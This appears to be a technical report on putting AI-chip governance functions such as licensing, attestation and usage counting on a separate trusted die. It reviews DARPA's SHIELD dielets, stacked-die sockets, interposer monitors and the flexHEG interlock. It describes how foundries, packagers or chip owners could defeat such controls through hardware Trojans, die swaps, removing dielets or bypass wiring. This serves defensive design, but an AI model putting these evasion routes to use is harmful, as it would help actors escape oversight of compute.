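# Putting AI Chip Governance Functions on a Separate Trusted Die

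## A trusted die beside an untrusted compute die

Hardware governance of AI chips means building mechanisms into the chips that check or limit how people use them. A chip might prove its identity to a remote inspector, report how much computation it has done, or stop when its authorization expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys such mechanisms and their possible uses, from enforcing export controls to checking compliance with international agreements. The circuits that do this are called governance functions, and trusting them requires trusting the factory that makes them.

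A designer who can't rely on one trusted factory for the whole chip can split it, putting the AI arithmetic on a large die from whatever factory can make it and the governance functions on a small die from a factory that the relying parties accept as honest. Both dies go in one package. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists a separate die as one possible location for the monitoring processor in its flexHEG proposal. The US defence research agency DARPA tried something smaller in its SHIELD programme, which aimed to authenticate ordinary chips with a tiny companion die. Most of the detailed engineering comes from defence electronics, where the concern was sabotage and spying, so applying it to AI governance requires some inference, and sometimes a lot.

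### Dies, foundries and packages

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. It prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A package protects the die and connects it to a circuit board. A "chip" may be a package with several dies inside, and a die designed to work with others in this way is called a chiplet. The dies can come from different factories and different generations of technology. *ToSHI*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, gives the example of a memory chiplet with 14-nanometre transistors beside a processor with 22-nanometre transistors, each made by a different foundry.

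Those lengths name the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, which engineers traditionally labelled by the size of the smallest transistor. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) uses the rule that a circuit's area shrinks with the square of that length and its energy use with the cube. The paper counts 13 top-end foundries in five countries. It puts India's technology at the time, 800 nm, 25 years behind the best and a hundred million times worse on the product of area and energy. The count is dated, but the reason for the gap still holds. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) explains that a country or company that wants a foundry under its own control usually cannot afford to keep it at the newest node.

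Packaging firms have two main ways to arrange dies. They can set them side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon whose wiring connects the dies above it (2.5D), or stack them vertically and connect them directly (3D), which shortens the wires but makes heat harder to remove. A passive interposer contains only wiring, while an active one also contains transistors, so it can process signals as well as carry them. Nabeel and colleagues put their security circuits in an active interposer, underneath the untrusted chiplets. The "companion" can therefore sit next to the compute die, on top of it or below it, and its position largely determines which signals pass through it.

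### What an untrusted foundry can do to a governance circuit

A foundry needs the complete layout of a die to make it, so it also has everything it needs to change the die. It could omit the governance circuit from some dies, or print the circuit but leave it disconnected. It could alter the circuit, for example so that a licence check also accepts a second, secret key. Security engineers call this kind of malicious change a hardware Trojan. The foundry could also make unauthorised copies. Vashistha and colleagues describe foundries making more dies than the customer ordered and selling the surplus through other channels. No regulator would have a record of a surplus AI chip.

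Inspection offers limited protection. An electrical test reveals a Trojan only if the test triggers it. Another method compares a die's power use with that of a known-good die, but a known-good die is hard to get when the only supplier is the one under suspicion. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips, which should work well against a change made to every die but works badly against a change made to only a few. If the foundry alters one die in a hundred and the inspector destroys a hundred at random, the chance of missing every altered die is 37 per cent, even if the imaging never fails. At that rate, a million chips would include 10,000 altered ones, which is the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie's design aims to prevent.

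Nabeel and colleagues add that anyone tampering with a die would naturally target its security circuits first, and that finding the tampering afterwards does not repair the chips, so the owner is left with hardware that nobody can rely on.

A small circuit avoids this problem because it does not need the newest node. Petrie estimates that a complete licence-checking block takes about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for verifying a digital signature. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Taken at face value, the square rule implies that moving the block from the H100's 4 nm class of process back to 90 nm would increase its area about 500-fold. It would then occupy the space of 20 million modern transistors, which is still under 0.03 per cent of an H100. Foundries that can make 90 nm chips are much easier to find. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, note that active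 interposers typically use 65 or 90 nm processes and judge it highly realistic to commission a fully trusted domestic facility to make them.

The arithmetic makes the idea look better than it is, for two reasons. First, checking a licence is a light job, and a trusted die that also had to inspect the compute die's data traffic would need far more circuitry and much faster connections. Second, Petrie wants thousands of copies of his block scattered through the compute die, so that an attacker has to defeat most of them without breaking the logic around them. A separate trusted die loses that protection but can be made by an honest manufacturer.

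### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity, state or activity that a remote party can check. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary. A device, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the expected firmware version, and issues a result. A relying party uses that result to decide, for example, whether to admit the device to a network or send it confidential data. Data centres already do this with AI chips. NVIDIA runs a cloud service that checks evidence from its graphics processors against reference values and returns signed tokens that other software can act on.

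A valid signature establishes which key signed a statement, but whether the statement is true depends on how the signer got its information. Birkholz and colleagues draw a distinction that is important for a two-die design, between the environment that collects and signs evidence and the target environment that the evidence describes. Their example is the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in many computers. It relies on another component to supply the measurements and will sign them even if they are false.

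A trusted die could end up in the same position. Its identity would be reliable, because a trusted foundry made the circuit that holds the key, but its reports about the compute die would be only as reliable as the signals the compute die sent it. Placing the root of trust (the component whose correct behaviour all the other security claims assume) outside the device under examination is not unusual. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* allows for a hardware root of trust inside or outside a device.

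### One licence cycle

A licence, in this setting, is a signed and limited permission to compute, which the hardware itself checks. Petrie sets out the cycle for a single security block:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, 128 bits long.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of treaty members. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back.
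3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry, and checks that the licence matches the nonce it issued. If both checks pass, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
4. Each authorised operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the chip halts the logic under its control until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from feeding the chip the same licence twice. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences across a fleet of chips, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The public key can verify signatures but cannot create them, so an attacker who reads every transistor on the chip learns nothing that would let them forge a licence. The scheme stops chips by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

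Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier described a version that needs only new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, and so could work on existing chips. Each licence specifies a particular chip, a serial number and a number of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or eleven and a half days at a billion cycles a second. The chip has to record used serial numbers in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Owners could stockpile unused licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a milder, commercial form of chip licensing, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain features of processors they own.

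The cycle's random number generator, signature check and stored allowance all fit easily on a trusted die. The two remaining pieces, which count operations on the compute die and stop them, do not. In Petrie's design, the security block performs a small essential job, such as addition or routing data packets, next to the logic that checks the licence. In a two-die package, the result of that check has to cross from one die to the other, and the untrusted foundry built the circuitry that receives it.

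### What the compute die might be

The untrusted compute die, which does the AI arithmetic, can be an analog chip instead of a leading-edge digital processor. An analog compute die represents numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages and currents, and uses the circuit's physical behavior to calculate with them. In one common design, a grid of memory cells stores a neural network's weights as electrical conductances, and the total currents along the wires give the result of a matrix multiplication.

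A photonic compute die does similar calculations with light. It encodes numbers in the strength or phase of a beam and multiplies and adds them as the light passes through modulators and detectors. It still needs electronics for memory and to convert signals between light and digital form.

A mature-node compute die is an ordinary digital processor made on an older process, perhaps 28 nm or larger. It needs more silicon and electricity than a leading-edge die to do the same work, but many more foundries can make it.

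All of these designs matter to governance because controls on AI chips currently rely on the small number of factories that can make the best ones, and these designs could come from other factories. Packaging is no obstacle in principle, since Vashistha and colleagues list the ability to combine different functions, process nodes and even materials among the main advantages of chiplets.

### Four adversaries

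The compute die's foundry can change anything on that die. If the split works as intended, the foundry can't change anything else, but it may still try to use the compute die to affect the trusted die. Two dies in a package can share power and heat as well as the die-to-die link, which carries signals between them. Wahby and colleagues studied using a trusted chip from an older foundry to check the work of an advanced untrusted one. They had to assume that the untrusted chip could influence the trusted one only through the defined interface. They suggest that this might require separate power supplies and shielding, but they don't examine the problem further.

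The packaging firm handles both dies and everything between them. It could leave out the trusted die, substitute a counterfeit, or add wiring that bypasses it. *SAFE-SiP* (2025), a proposal for authenticating chiplets, includes in its threat model a foundry that hides backdoors in the interposer to listen to traffic between dies. Checking the finished package is difficult because, as Vashistha and colleagues report, acoustic microscopy cannot make out the smallest solder bumps joining a die to an interposer, and the more reliable inspections destroy the package. Much of the encouraging defence work assumes an honest packaging firm. Nabeel and colleagues require trusted assembly, and Wahby and colleagues require a trusted integrator. *AuthenTree* (2025), another authentication scheme, assumes instead that no single party in the supply chain should be inherently trusted. Compute dies that travel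 separately can also be diverted on the way to the packaging plant, before they are joined to the trusted die. Petrie and Aarne observe that diverting parts before the monitor is added is harder when the monitoring circuit is on the main die.

The chip's owner has the finished package and can work on it in private for as long as they like. They control its power, temperature and network connection, and can open it up. Chip security usually aims to protect the owner, but here the owner is the potential attacker. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from owners who will spend little and fear discovery, through owners who will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, to owners who do not care who finds out. Petrie's main case is a clandestine project with a billion dollars, and his harder case is a state. Nabeel and colleagues exclude physical attacks by end users, which was reasonable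 for a government agency guarding its own computers but omits a major threat for AI governance. Building the trusted die on an older process may make it easier to attack. Petrie relies on circuits below 7 nm being too small for most ion-beam tools to edit, and a trusted die at 65 or 90 nm would not have that protection.

The chip's owner also has to trust the foundry that makes the trusted die and the authority that controls it. The authority holds the signing keys and has a say in the design, so it can withhold licences from legitimate users or, if it builds in a backdoor, spy on their work. Petrie and Aarne raise the possibility of a state using such a mechanism to sabotage a rival's AI chips, either openly or by introducing subtle errors. A thief who stole the authority's private key could sign unlimited licences, and if the authority lost every copy of the key, the chips would stop working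 permanently. Petrie's remedies include requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and giving different batches of chips different keys.

The designer of a two-die system has to answer three questions about these adversaries. The first is what information about the compute die reaches the trusted die, since Williams and colleagues find that a separate security chiplet is limited to whatever the network between the dies delivers to it. The second is how the trusted die can establish which compute die it is attached to, since a packaging firm or an owner might have swapped in a different one. The third is whether the compute die still works if someone removes the trusted die or never installs it.

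## What DARPA's SHIELD dielet authenticates

SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) is the closest thing to a working precedent for a trusted companion die, but its die exchanges no information with the chip it accompanies. DARPA wanted to keep counterfeit parts out of military equipment, a narrower aim than AI governance. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), which announced the programme, linked more than a million suspect parts to known supply chain compromises over the previous two years.

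Bernstein, Kane and Lantman (2018), in *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, describe a Joint Strike Fighter component that changed hands 15 times before final installation. They use "counterfeit" for a part that the original manufacturer made but that someone sells as better than it is, such as a used part re-marked as new, a part that failed its tests, or a surplus part from an unlicensed production run. A "clone" is made by another manufacturer and may contain altered functions. The 2014 announcement promised "100 percent assurance" against both, but DARPA's later programme page sets the more modest goal of making counterfeiting too complex and slow to be worth the money.

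### The dielet

DARPA asked for a die 100 micrometres (µm) on each side, about the width of a human hair, and called it a dielet. The manufacturer of an ordinary chip, called the host, would put a dielet inside the chip's package or attach it to the outside. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) gives the limits as up to 100,000 transistors, less than 50 microwatts of power and a price below one cent. The designers had to fit an encryption engine, a two-way radio and tamper sensors within those limits.

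That is two and a half times Petrie's estimate for a licence check, so even a die this small has room for useful governance logic. DARPA's contractors made it this small using fairly advanced processes, 14 nm in one case, but by the square rule the same circuit at 90 nm would be only 0.64 mm on a side.

The dielet has no battery. A reader held against the package powers it by radio only during a check, so its tamper sensors have to work without electricity the rest of the time. Freifeld and Chaparala, in *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, describe the version they developed at Draper, a US research laboratory. A trusted site stores electric charge on an isolated conductor inside the dielet. Heat or X-rays drain some of the charge, and the next reading shows how much is left. In tests, the voltage tracked the number of "thermal events", each about 90 seconds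 above 200 °C, roughly what a chip goes through when someone solders it to a board or melts the solder to remove it. A new chip has to be soldered at least once, so a reading is useful evidence only if it shows an extra event.

The same sensor responds to X-ray imaging. Freifeld and Chaparala estimate that a dose of 700 rads would shift the voltage about as much as one thermal event, while a detailed X-ray scan typically delivers about 20,000 rads. They also report one limit on this response, which is that a quarter of a millimetre of Kovar, an alloy, would have blocked all the X-rays in their test.

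Draper also made the dielet break when someone tries to remove it. The engineers thinned a test wafer to 10 µm and etched a pattern 7 µm deep into the back, which left only 3 µm of silicon in places. Prising the dielet out should either shatter it or strain its circuits enough to ruin them, but the dielet also has to survive packaging and normal use. Balancing these requirements took many attempts, and some patterns made the die stronger.

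### The Northrop Grumman and SRI designs

Two teams built complete dielets, one led by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the other by the research institute SRI International. Industry Tap reports awards of $12.3 million to Northrop, $6.8 million to SRI and $4.1 million to Draper. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* puts the whole four-year programme at $50 million.

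| | Northrop Grumman | SRI International |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 14 nm | 28 nm, at TSMC |
| Size | 100 × 100 × 20 µm | 100 × 100 × 30 µm |
| Radio | near-field, with an on-board antenna | near-field, with two on-chip antennas |
| Identity and key | 320 bits of one-time-programmable memory | 64-bit ID and 256-bit key in non-volatile memory |

The dimensions of Northrop's dielet come from the team's paper, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"*. For its foundry, SRI chose TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's leading AI chips, so SHIELD is an awkward model of trusted manufacture. SHIELD needed a companion die that counterfeiters could not copy. That is a weaker requirement than having rival governments both accept the die as trustworthy.

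In *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, Kane, Braun and colleagues explain that SRI used on-chip antennas because ordinary radio tags need an external one, which would be hard to fit inside a chip package. SRI wrote each dielet's key into memory during testing, before cutting the wafer, and gave a copy to the verification server. Northrop's memory supplier, Kilopass (2017), describes a similar arrangement, with the identifier and key in a memory block that takes up less than 0.003 square millimetres of the dielet's 0.01 square millimetres.

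Serge Leef, who managed SHIELD for DARPA towards its end, says in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that the dielet's identity came from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives an identifier or key from random manufacturing variation. The contractors' descriptions are more specific and mention only stored keys, so they probably describe the finished dielets more accurately.

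SRI's design uses AES, a symmetric cipher, so the server holds the same secret key as each dielet. Anyone who steals the server's keys can impersonate every dielet in the field. That risk may be tolerable when one defence department is checking its own spare parts, but under an international agreement, the party running the server could fabricate evidence that a chip was present. Petrie's licence scheme avoids this problem because the verifier holds nothing that could forge a signature.

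### One check, step by step

DARPA's 2014 outline and SRI's working system follow much the same sequence:

1. An inspector holds a probe against the marked spot on the package. Scientific American gives the working distance as half a millimetre. The probe's radio field switches the dielet on.
2. The dielet transmits its serial number, and a phone or tablet connected to the probe uploads it to a central server.
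3. The server sends back a challenge, a value for the dielet to encrypt. The challenge itself travels unencrypted.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the answer, along with the readings from its tamper sensors.
5. The server checks the answer against its own copy of the key, looks at the sensor readings and reports a pass or a fail.

SRI ran its server on Amazon's cloud, and Bernstein and colleagues report that a complete check took one to two seconds, including the internet delay. Each check uses a new challenge, so replaying a recorded reply from an earlier check does not work.

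Jin and van Dijk (2019), in *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, found a serious weakness in the example protocol that DARPA had published with its call for proposals. A counterfeiter who moved dielets from one set of chips to another could check privately whether the move had disturbed their sensors, then sell only the chips with undisturbed dielets. The server would never receive any sign of the tampering, so the counterfeiter avoided most of the risk that the sensors were supposed to add to removing a dielet.

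Jin and van Dijk fix this flaw by adding a counter to the encryption, so that the same sensor readings never produce the same reply twice. Their version also needs one encryption instead of two and cuts the transmitted data from 448 bits to 258. To address theft or substitution between the factory that makes the dielets and the plant that installs them, they have each dielet generate its own key and serial number, and they activate the dielet in two stages. They still assume that both the factory and the plant are honest.

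The probe also has to be close to the dielet and well aligned with it. Collins (2021), in *On-chip RF interrogation for heterogeneous RFIDS*, a patent assigned to BAE Systems, calculates that at 24 GHz and a distance of 1 mm, the probe would have to emit at least 4 watts to deliver the microwatt that a typical dielet needs. It would also have to be within 0.6 mm of perfect alignment to keep two-thirds of the magnetic field. Gong, Gao and colleagues, in *RF and Acoustic methods for Power & Communication*, worked on extra coils that would extend the range to 10 cm. At that distance, about one part in 16,000 of the power arrives, so a dielet drawing 50 microwatts would need nearly a watt from the transmitter, before further losses. They also built an ultrasonic receiver, because radio does not suit metal packages.

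All of this would be inconvenient in an AI data centre, where accelerators sit under metal heat sinks or cold plates. Staff would have to dismantle thousands of them to hold a probe half a millimetre from each dielet. Collins proposes building the reader's coil into the host die, about 20 µm from the dielet, and connecting to it through a wired port. That would allow remote checks, but in an AI package the untrusted foundry would make the coil. The foundry could sabotage the coil to block the dielet's replies, but it could not forge a reply without the key.

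### How far the programme got

In 2015, DARPA's researchers used dummy dielets to practise cutting, sorting and placing objects the size of a dust speck. SRI later put a working dielet into a well in the package of a Xilinx programmable chip and authenticated the dielet with a hand-held reader. This is the clearest public demonstration that a very small die with its own key can share a package with an unrelated commercial chip.

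RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) reported that Northrop's team planned to deliver 1,000 dielets by January 2018 and then test them with equipment manufacturers, in a trial that would include planted counterfeits. Under that plan, production could have started in 2019. In January 2019, Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* reported that DARPA was still testing two prototypes. Later that year, Leef told AFCEA that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment, and that DARPA was looking for organisations to adopt it. One large defence contractor was considering it for tracking parts, and DARPA was talking to chip companies about licensing.

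The planted-counterfeit trial would have been the most informative test for governance, because it would have measured the detection rate against people trying to get bad parts through. DARPA's and the contractors' accounts of SHIELD include neither such a rate nor an estimate of how often a skilled attacker could remove a dielet intact, which the whole scheme depends on.

The one-cent price is easier to believe. RFID Journal reports that a 300 mm wafer would yield 3.5 million dielets, which would bring in $35,000 at a cent each. The price of the silicon was probably never the obstacle, but someone also had to pay to handle, install and enrol the dielets and to keep a server running for decades. Chip manufacturers would have borne much of that cost, although they were not the ones suffering most from counterfeits.

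DARPA now lists SHIELD as complete and no longer maintains its page. The agency's next programme in this area, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, which Leef also ran, aimed to generate security circuits automatically within a chip's own design. That approach makes sense if the main problem is that designers leave security out, but it does not help if the foundry is untrusted. In 2018, Bernstein and colleagues had already suggested copying the dielet's circuit into spare space on the host die, and said that this could secure chips from an untrusted factory. But the host's foundry would then make the security circuit too, and the dielet was trustworthy because that foundry did not make it.

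### What a valid reply proves

The 2014 announcement specified no electrical connection between the dielet and the host. This suited spare parts, since a manufacturer could add a dielet to any chip without redesigning the chip. But without a connection, a valid reply proves only that a dielet with the right key is within range of the probe. Any conclusion about the host also assumes that the installer put the dielet with the right chip and that nobody has separated them since.

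#### A dielet moved to another package

SHIELD has several defences against moving a dielet to another part. The dielet may break when it is removed, its sensors may record the heat of removal, and the server keeps a record of which part it belongs to. An inspector can compare that record with the markings on the package, but markings are easy to fake, and the record includes no property of the host die that the server could measure.

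These defences were meant to stop counterfeiters, who need to make a profit on each part. A counterfeiter would lose money by spending an afternoon of careful microscope work on a recycled chip that sells for a few dollars, especially if most attempts fail. AI accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so an attacker could afford to ruin many dielets for each one that survived, and could readily get them from burnt-out accelerators.

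An AI chip's owner might also try to evade controls by separating the chip from its dielet, whereas a counterfeiter needs to put a genuine dielet on a bad chip. The owner could leave the dielet at the registered address to answer inspections and run the chip somewhere else. Draper's fragile silicon makes it harder to remove the dielet intact, but the host chip still works without it.

Researchers have since tried to tie tags more closely to the objects they are attached to. *A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* (2024) describes a tag that sends very high-frequency radio waves into the glue underneath it, where metal particles scatter them in a pattern unique to that piece of glue. The tag measures the pattern through 16 combinations of transmitting and receiving slots. Moving the tag to another object would require new glue, which would produce a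 different pattern. This is better than relying on the tag to break, but it authenticates the joint between the tag and the surface, so an attacker who can replace what lies beneath the surface can leave the joint intact.

#### A genuine dielet beside an altered compute die

If the foundry adds a hardware Trojan to the compute die and an honest packaging firm then installs a genuine dielet beside it, every SHIELD check will pass. The dielet is authentic, its sensors are undisturbed, and the server's record correctly identifies the part that the packaging firm received. The supply model that Bernstein and colleagues propose has the same gap, because the manufacturer ships finished products to a SHIELD facility, which attaches dielets to whatever arrives, certifies it, and sends it on.

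DARPA's promise that SHIELD would stop clones with hidden functions holds for clones from outside the authorised supply chain, since those would have no dielet. It does not cover chips altered inside that chain. DARPA had two other programmes, TRUST and IRIS, alongside SHIELD for the wider set of threats to chips, and Bernstein and colleagues show the three as a combined defence.

SHIELD partly protects against overproduction. If an independent party hands out 10,000 dielets, the packaging firm can produce at most 10,000 chips that pass the check, however many compute dies the foundry made. But the surplus chips still work, and SHIELD depends on whoever holds a chip wanting to know whether it is genuine. A military buyer would refuse the surplus chips because it wants authentic parts, while a buyer who wants unregistered computing power would welcome a chip without a dielet.

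#### A host running an unlicensed workload

SHIELD cannot show whether its host chip has been training models. The dielet is normally switched off while the host trains, and even when switched on, it has no wire for receiving data about the training. Its sensors can't detect training either. Freifeld and Chaparala designed their sensor to ignore ordinary temperatures so that it wouldn't discharge on its own, and AI chips run far below the 200 °C of a soldering oven. The dielet on a chip that has trained models continuously for a year should therefore give as clean a reply as the dielet on an identical chip that has stayed in its box.

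### Identifying, monitoring and controlling

Governance proposals for AI chips include identifying, monitoring and controlling them, and these three capabilities need different connections between the dies. The trusted die can identify itself with a secret key, but identifying the compute die also requires either joining the two dies inseparably or testing the compute die's own characteristics. Monitoring what the chip computes, or at least how much, requires signals from the compute die that the untrusted foundry cannot easily falsify. To control the chip, the trusted die must be able to slow or stop the computation, so it has to sit in the path of something the compute die needs.

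SHIELD identifies the dielet. If the packaging is good and the installer is honest, an inspector can also reasonably infer which chip the dielet is attached to. The sensors provide some evidence of how the package has been handled, which would help an inspector who suspected that someone had opened it or taken it off its board. SHIELD does not monitor computation and cannot control the chip.

The dielet could still be worth a cent per chip. A regulator with a register of AI chips could send inspectors to check a random sample, and missing or damaged dielets would give them a reason to investigate. The inspectors would need physical access, and an owner who refused it would still have a working chip. For anything beyond this, the trusted die needs a wired connection to the host chip, which DARPA left out. Adding one means redesigning the package and perhaps the compute die. It also exposes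 the trusted die to electrical signals from the untrusted foundry's hardware, which SHIELD's design avoids.

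## What the trusted die can observe and block

A wired connection could give the trusted die the information that SHIELD's dielet lacked, but how much depends on where the die sits. Engineers have designed security circuits for a separate chip next to the processor, a die stacked on top of it, the interposer underneath it, and the path that data takes in and out.

### A separate coprocessor

A coprocessor is a second chip that does particular jobs for the main processor, such as encryption. It receives only what the main processor sends it, over a slow connection. Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues (2010), in *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration*, put a typical coprocessor connection at up to 8 bytes wide and about 400 MHz, with a delay of more than 200 processor cycles. A die stacked on the processor could use connections 128 bytes wide at 2 GHz or more. These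 figures work out to 256 gigabytes a second for the stacked die and 3.2 for the coprocessor. Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues (2013), in *A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development*, concluded that a coprocessor can offer the main processor a service but cannot monitor or override the main processor's internal signals.

A modern coprocessor could do somewhat better. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a monitoring device into a spare PCIe slot, the standard connector for add-in cards. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, so the monitor could fetch data this way. But each reading would pass through several other components, where a skilled attacker might falsify it. If an untrusted foundry made the compute die, the die itself could falsify the data, since it controls access to its own memory. A coprocessor that detected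 a problem could raise an alarm or refuse to sign an attestation, but the computation would continue.

### A die stacked on the processor

Valamehr and colleagues therefore propose stacking the trusted die on the processor, where short vertical wires can reach signals in the middle of the chip. They call the trusted die the control plane and the processor the computation plane. The processor's designers have to build in sockets, which are the points where the vertical wires attach. Through a socket, the trusted die can do four things to a signal:

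- Tapping copies the signal to the trusted die while the original continues on its way.
- Disabling stops the signal, for example to cut one processor core off from a shared connection.
- Overriding replaces the signal with a value that the trusted die supplies.
- Rerouting sends the signal up to the trusted die and blocks its original path. The trusted die can examine or process it, then use an override to put the result back.

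A die stacked on top cannot physically cut a wire in the processor below, so the processor's designers build a transistor into that wire to act as a switch. A resistor keeps the switch closed by default, so the processor also works with nothing stacked on it. The trusted die blocks the signal by changing one voltage, which opens the switch. Valamehr and colleagues adapted this from power gating, a technique many chips already use to turn off idle circuits. They confirmed in circuit simulations that signals pass normally without the trusted die and that the trusted die can control them when it is present.

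Their worked example protects a cache, the small fast memory inside a processor. When two programs share a cache, one can sometimes work out the other's encryption key by noticing which of its own entries the other has displaced. The trusted die keeps a table of which entries are locked and for which program. It taps the address of each memory request, looks it up in the table, and overrides the cache's "write" signal if the request would displace a locked entry. This takes fewer than 100 vertical wires. On a programmable chip, the cache could run at 151 MHz and the monitor at 217 MHz, so the monitor did not slow the cache. In simulations, locking a quarter of the cache slowed ordinary programs by 0.2 per cent on average.

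The sockets take up little space. Valamehr and colleagues designed a general-purpose socket that can do any of the four operations and compared its area with that of a small processor, both at 90 nm. Adding 128 sockets increased the processor's area by about 4.5 per cent, and the share would be smaller on a larger chip. Putting a socket on every signal would be impractical, so the designers have to choose the most useful places in advance, such as registers, control signals and shared buses.

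A governance version could tap the signals that start matrix operations, count them, and disable a data bus when the licence's allowance reaches zero. It would then do the two jobs in Petrie's licence cycle, counting and stopping, that a trusted die could not do alone. That such a mechanism could work is an inference from work on general-purpose processors, and it would depend on the compute die's sockets working as designed.

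Valamehr and colleagues' threat model covers malicious software and accidental design flaws in the processor, but explicitly excludes hardware Trojans. They did not think it was yet possible to build a trustworthy system by adding a layer of trusted hardware to a processor "riddled with malicious inclusions". A hostile foundry could tamper with the sockets, since it makes them along with the compute die. It could connect a tap to a dummy counter that always reports light use, or run a second wire around a disabling switch so that data keeps flowing after the trusted die opens the switch.

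A stacked die therefore has the best access of any position but relies most heavily on the untrusted foundry. It would suit a regulator who trusts the foundry but worries about the chip's owner, although such a regulator could also put the governance functions on the main die. Valamehr and colleagues tested the design on programmable chips, and in 2013 they still listed building a real stacked prototype as future work.

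### Monitors in the interposer

Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, avoid the sockets, pointing out that someone who tampered with a processor could feed false data to a monitor stacked on it. Their monitors sit in an active interposer and check only the traffic that a die must send through the interposer to reach anything else.

Their test design has four processor chiplets, each with 16 small ARM cores, and four memory chiplets. All of them communicate over a bus, a shared set of wires, inside the interposer. A monitor stands between the bus and each memory chiplet and checks every request:

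1. A processor chiplet asks to read or write at some address.
2. The interposer labels the request with the number of the chiplet it came from.
3. The monitor looks for a rule that allows this chiplet to do this kind of access at this address.
4. If the request is a write, the monitor also compares the data with a list of values that the chiplet may not write there, such as a secret key. This takes one extra clock cycle.
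5. The monitor passes an allowed request to the memory. It drops any other request, including one that matches no rule, and sends an error message back.

A separate trusted unit writes the rules, so software on the processor chiplets cannot change them.

The labelling in step 2 stops one chiplet from posing as another. In many systems, the sender fills in its own identity, so a malicious sender can fill in someone else's. Here, circuits in the interposer attach the label based on which physical connections the request arrived through. Williams and colleagues describe forging an identity under this arrangement as physically impossible. But the label identifies a place in the package, so if someone attached a different die there, its requests would get the same label.

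Williams and colleagues also describe an attack that bypasses the original monitors. Processors that share memory cache recent data and exchange coherence messages to keep their copies consistent, but the monitors do not check these messages. A Trojan in one chiplet could use them to claim exclusive ownership of a piece of memory it has no permission to use, collect the other chiplets' acknowledgements, and then overwrite the memory with a false value.

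The later design adds checkers that compare each coherence message with the sender's permissions and halt the system if they find a violation. On a simulated 64-core system, the checkers slowed benchmark programs by about 4 per cent on average, and slowed programs that exchange many coherence messages by more. The 4 per cent figure does not include the original monitors. The interposer's logic fills only 2.68 per cent of its available area.

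An interposer under an AI accelerator could carry all the traffic between the compute die and its memory. When a licence expired, monitors in the interposer could block every memory request, leaving the compute die with only the data already inside it. This method does not rely on any circuit that the untrusted foundry made, unlike a disabling switch in a socket.

The monitors would be much worse at distinguishing one job from another. They check which chiplet requests which address, and an authorised training run can use the same addresses as an unauthorised one. The check on written data is easy to evade because it looks for particular values, and a malicious die could scramble a secret before writing it. The test design's small cores and 32-bit bus are very different from those of an AI accelerator, so the overhead of checking traffic at full speed is unknown.

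The same circuits could go in a separate trusted chiplet if the interposer's wiring sent all traffic through it. This design is closer to the small companion die discussed here. Nabeel and colleagues mention it but warn that it could limit bandwidth.

### The flexHEG interlock

FlexHEG applies the same idea to AI governance. Its central component, the guarantee processor, collects information about what an accelerator is doing, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. Petrie and Aarne prefer a separate processor to the accelerator's own because it would be small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, and its designers could publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator's secrets.

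The guarantee processor needs reliable information, and Petrie and Aarne's strongest proposal for providing it is an interlock, a component that data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The interlock can record or block this traffic. Because it works from the outside, it can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes it easier to adapt to unfamiliar designs and, in this setting, to untrusted ones. An interlock could be a chiplet beside the accelerator, part of its memory, a separate network device, or a block on the accelerator's own die, though this last option is no use if the foundry is the adversary.

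An interlock closer to the compute die can access more of the work but has to handle more data. Petrie and Aarne give the following rates for an Nvidia H100. The last column is inferred from where each connection leads.

| Connection | Data rate | What an interlock there would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its own memory | about 3,000 GB/s | work on data already inside the compute die |
| NVLink, between nearby accelerators | 900 GB/s | work that uses only the accelerator's own memory |
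| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | work shared among accelerators joined by NVLink |

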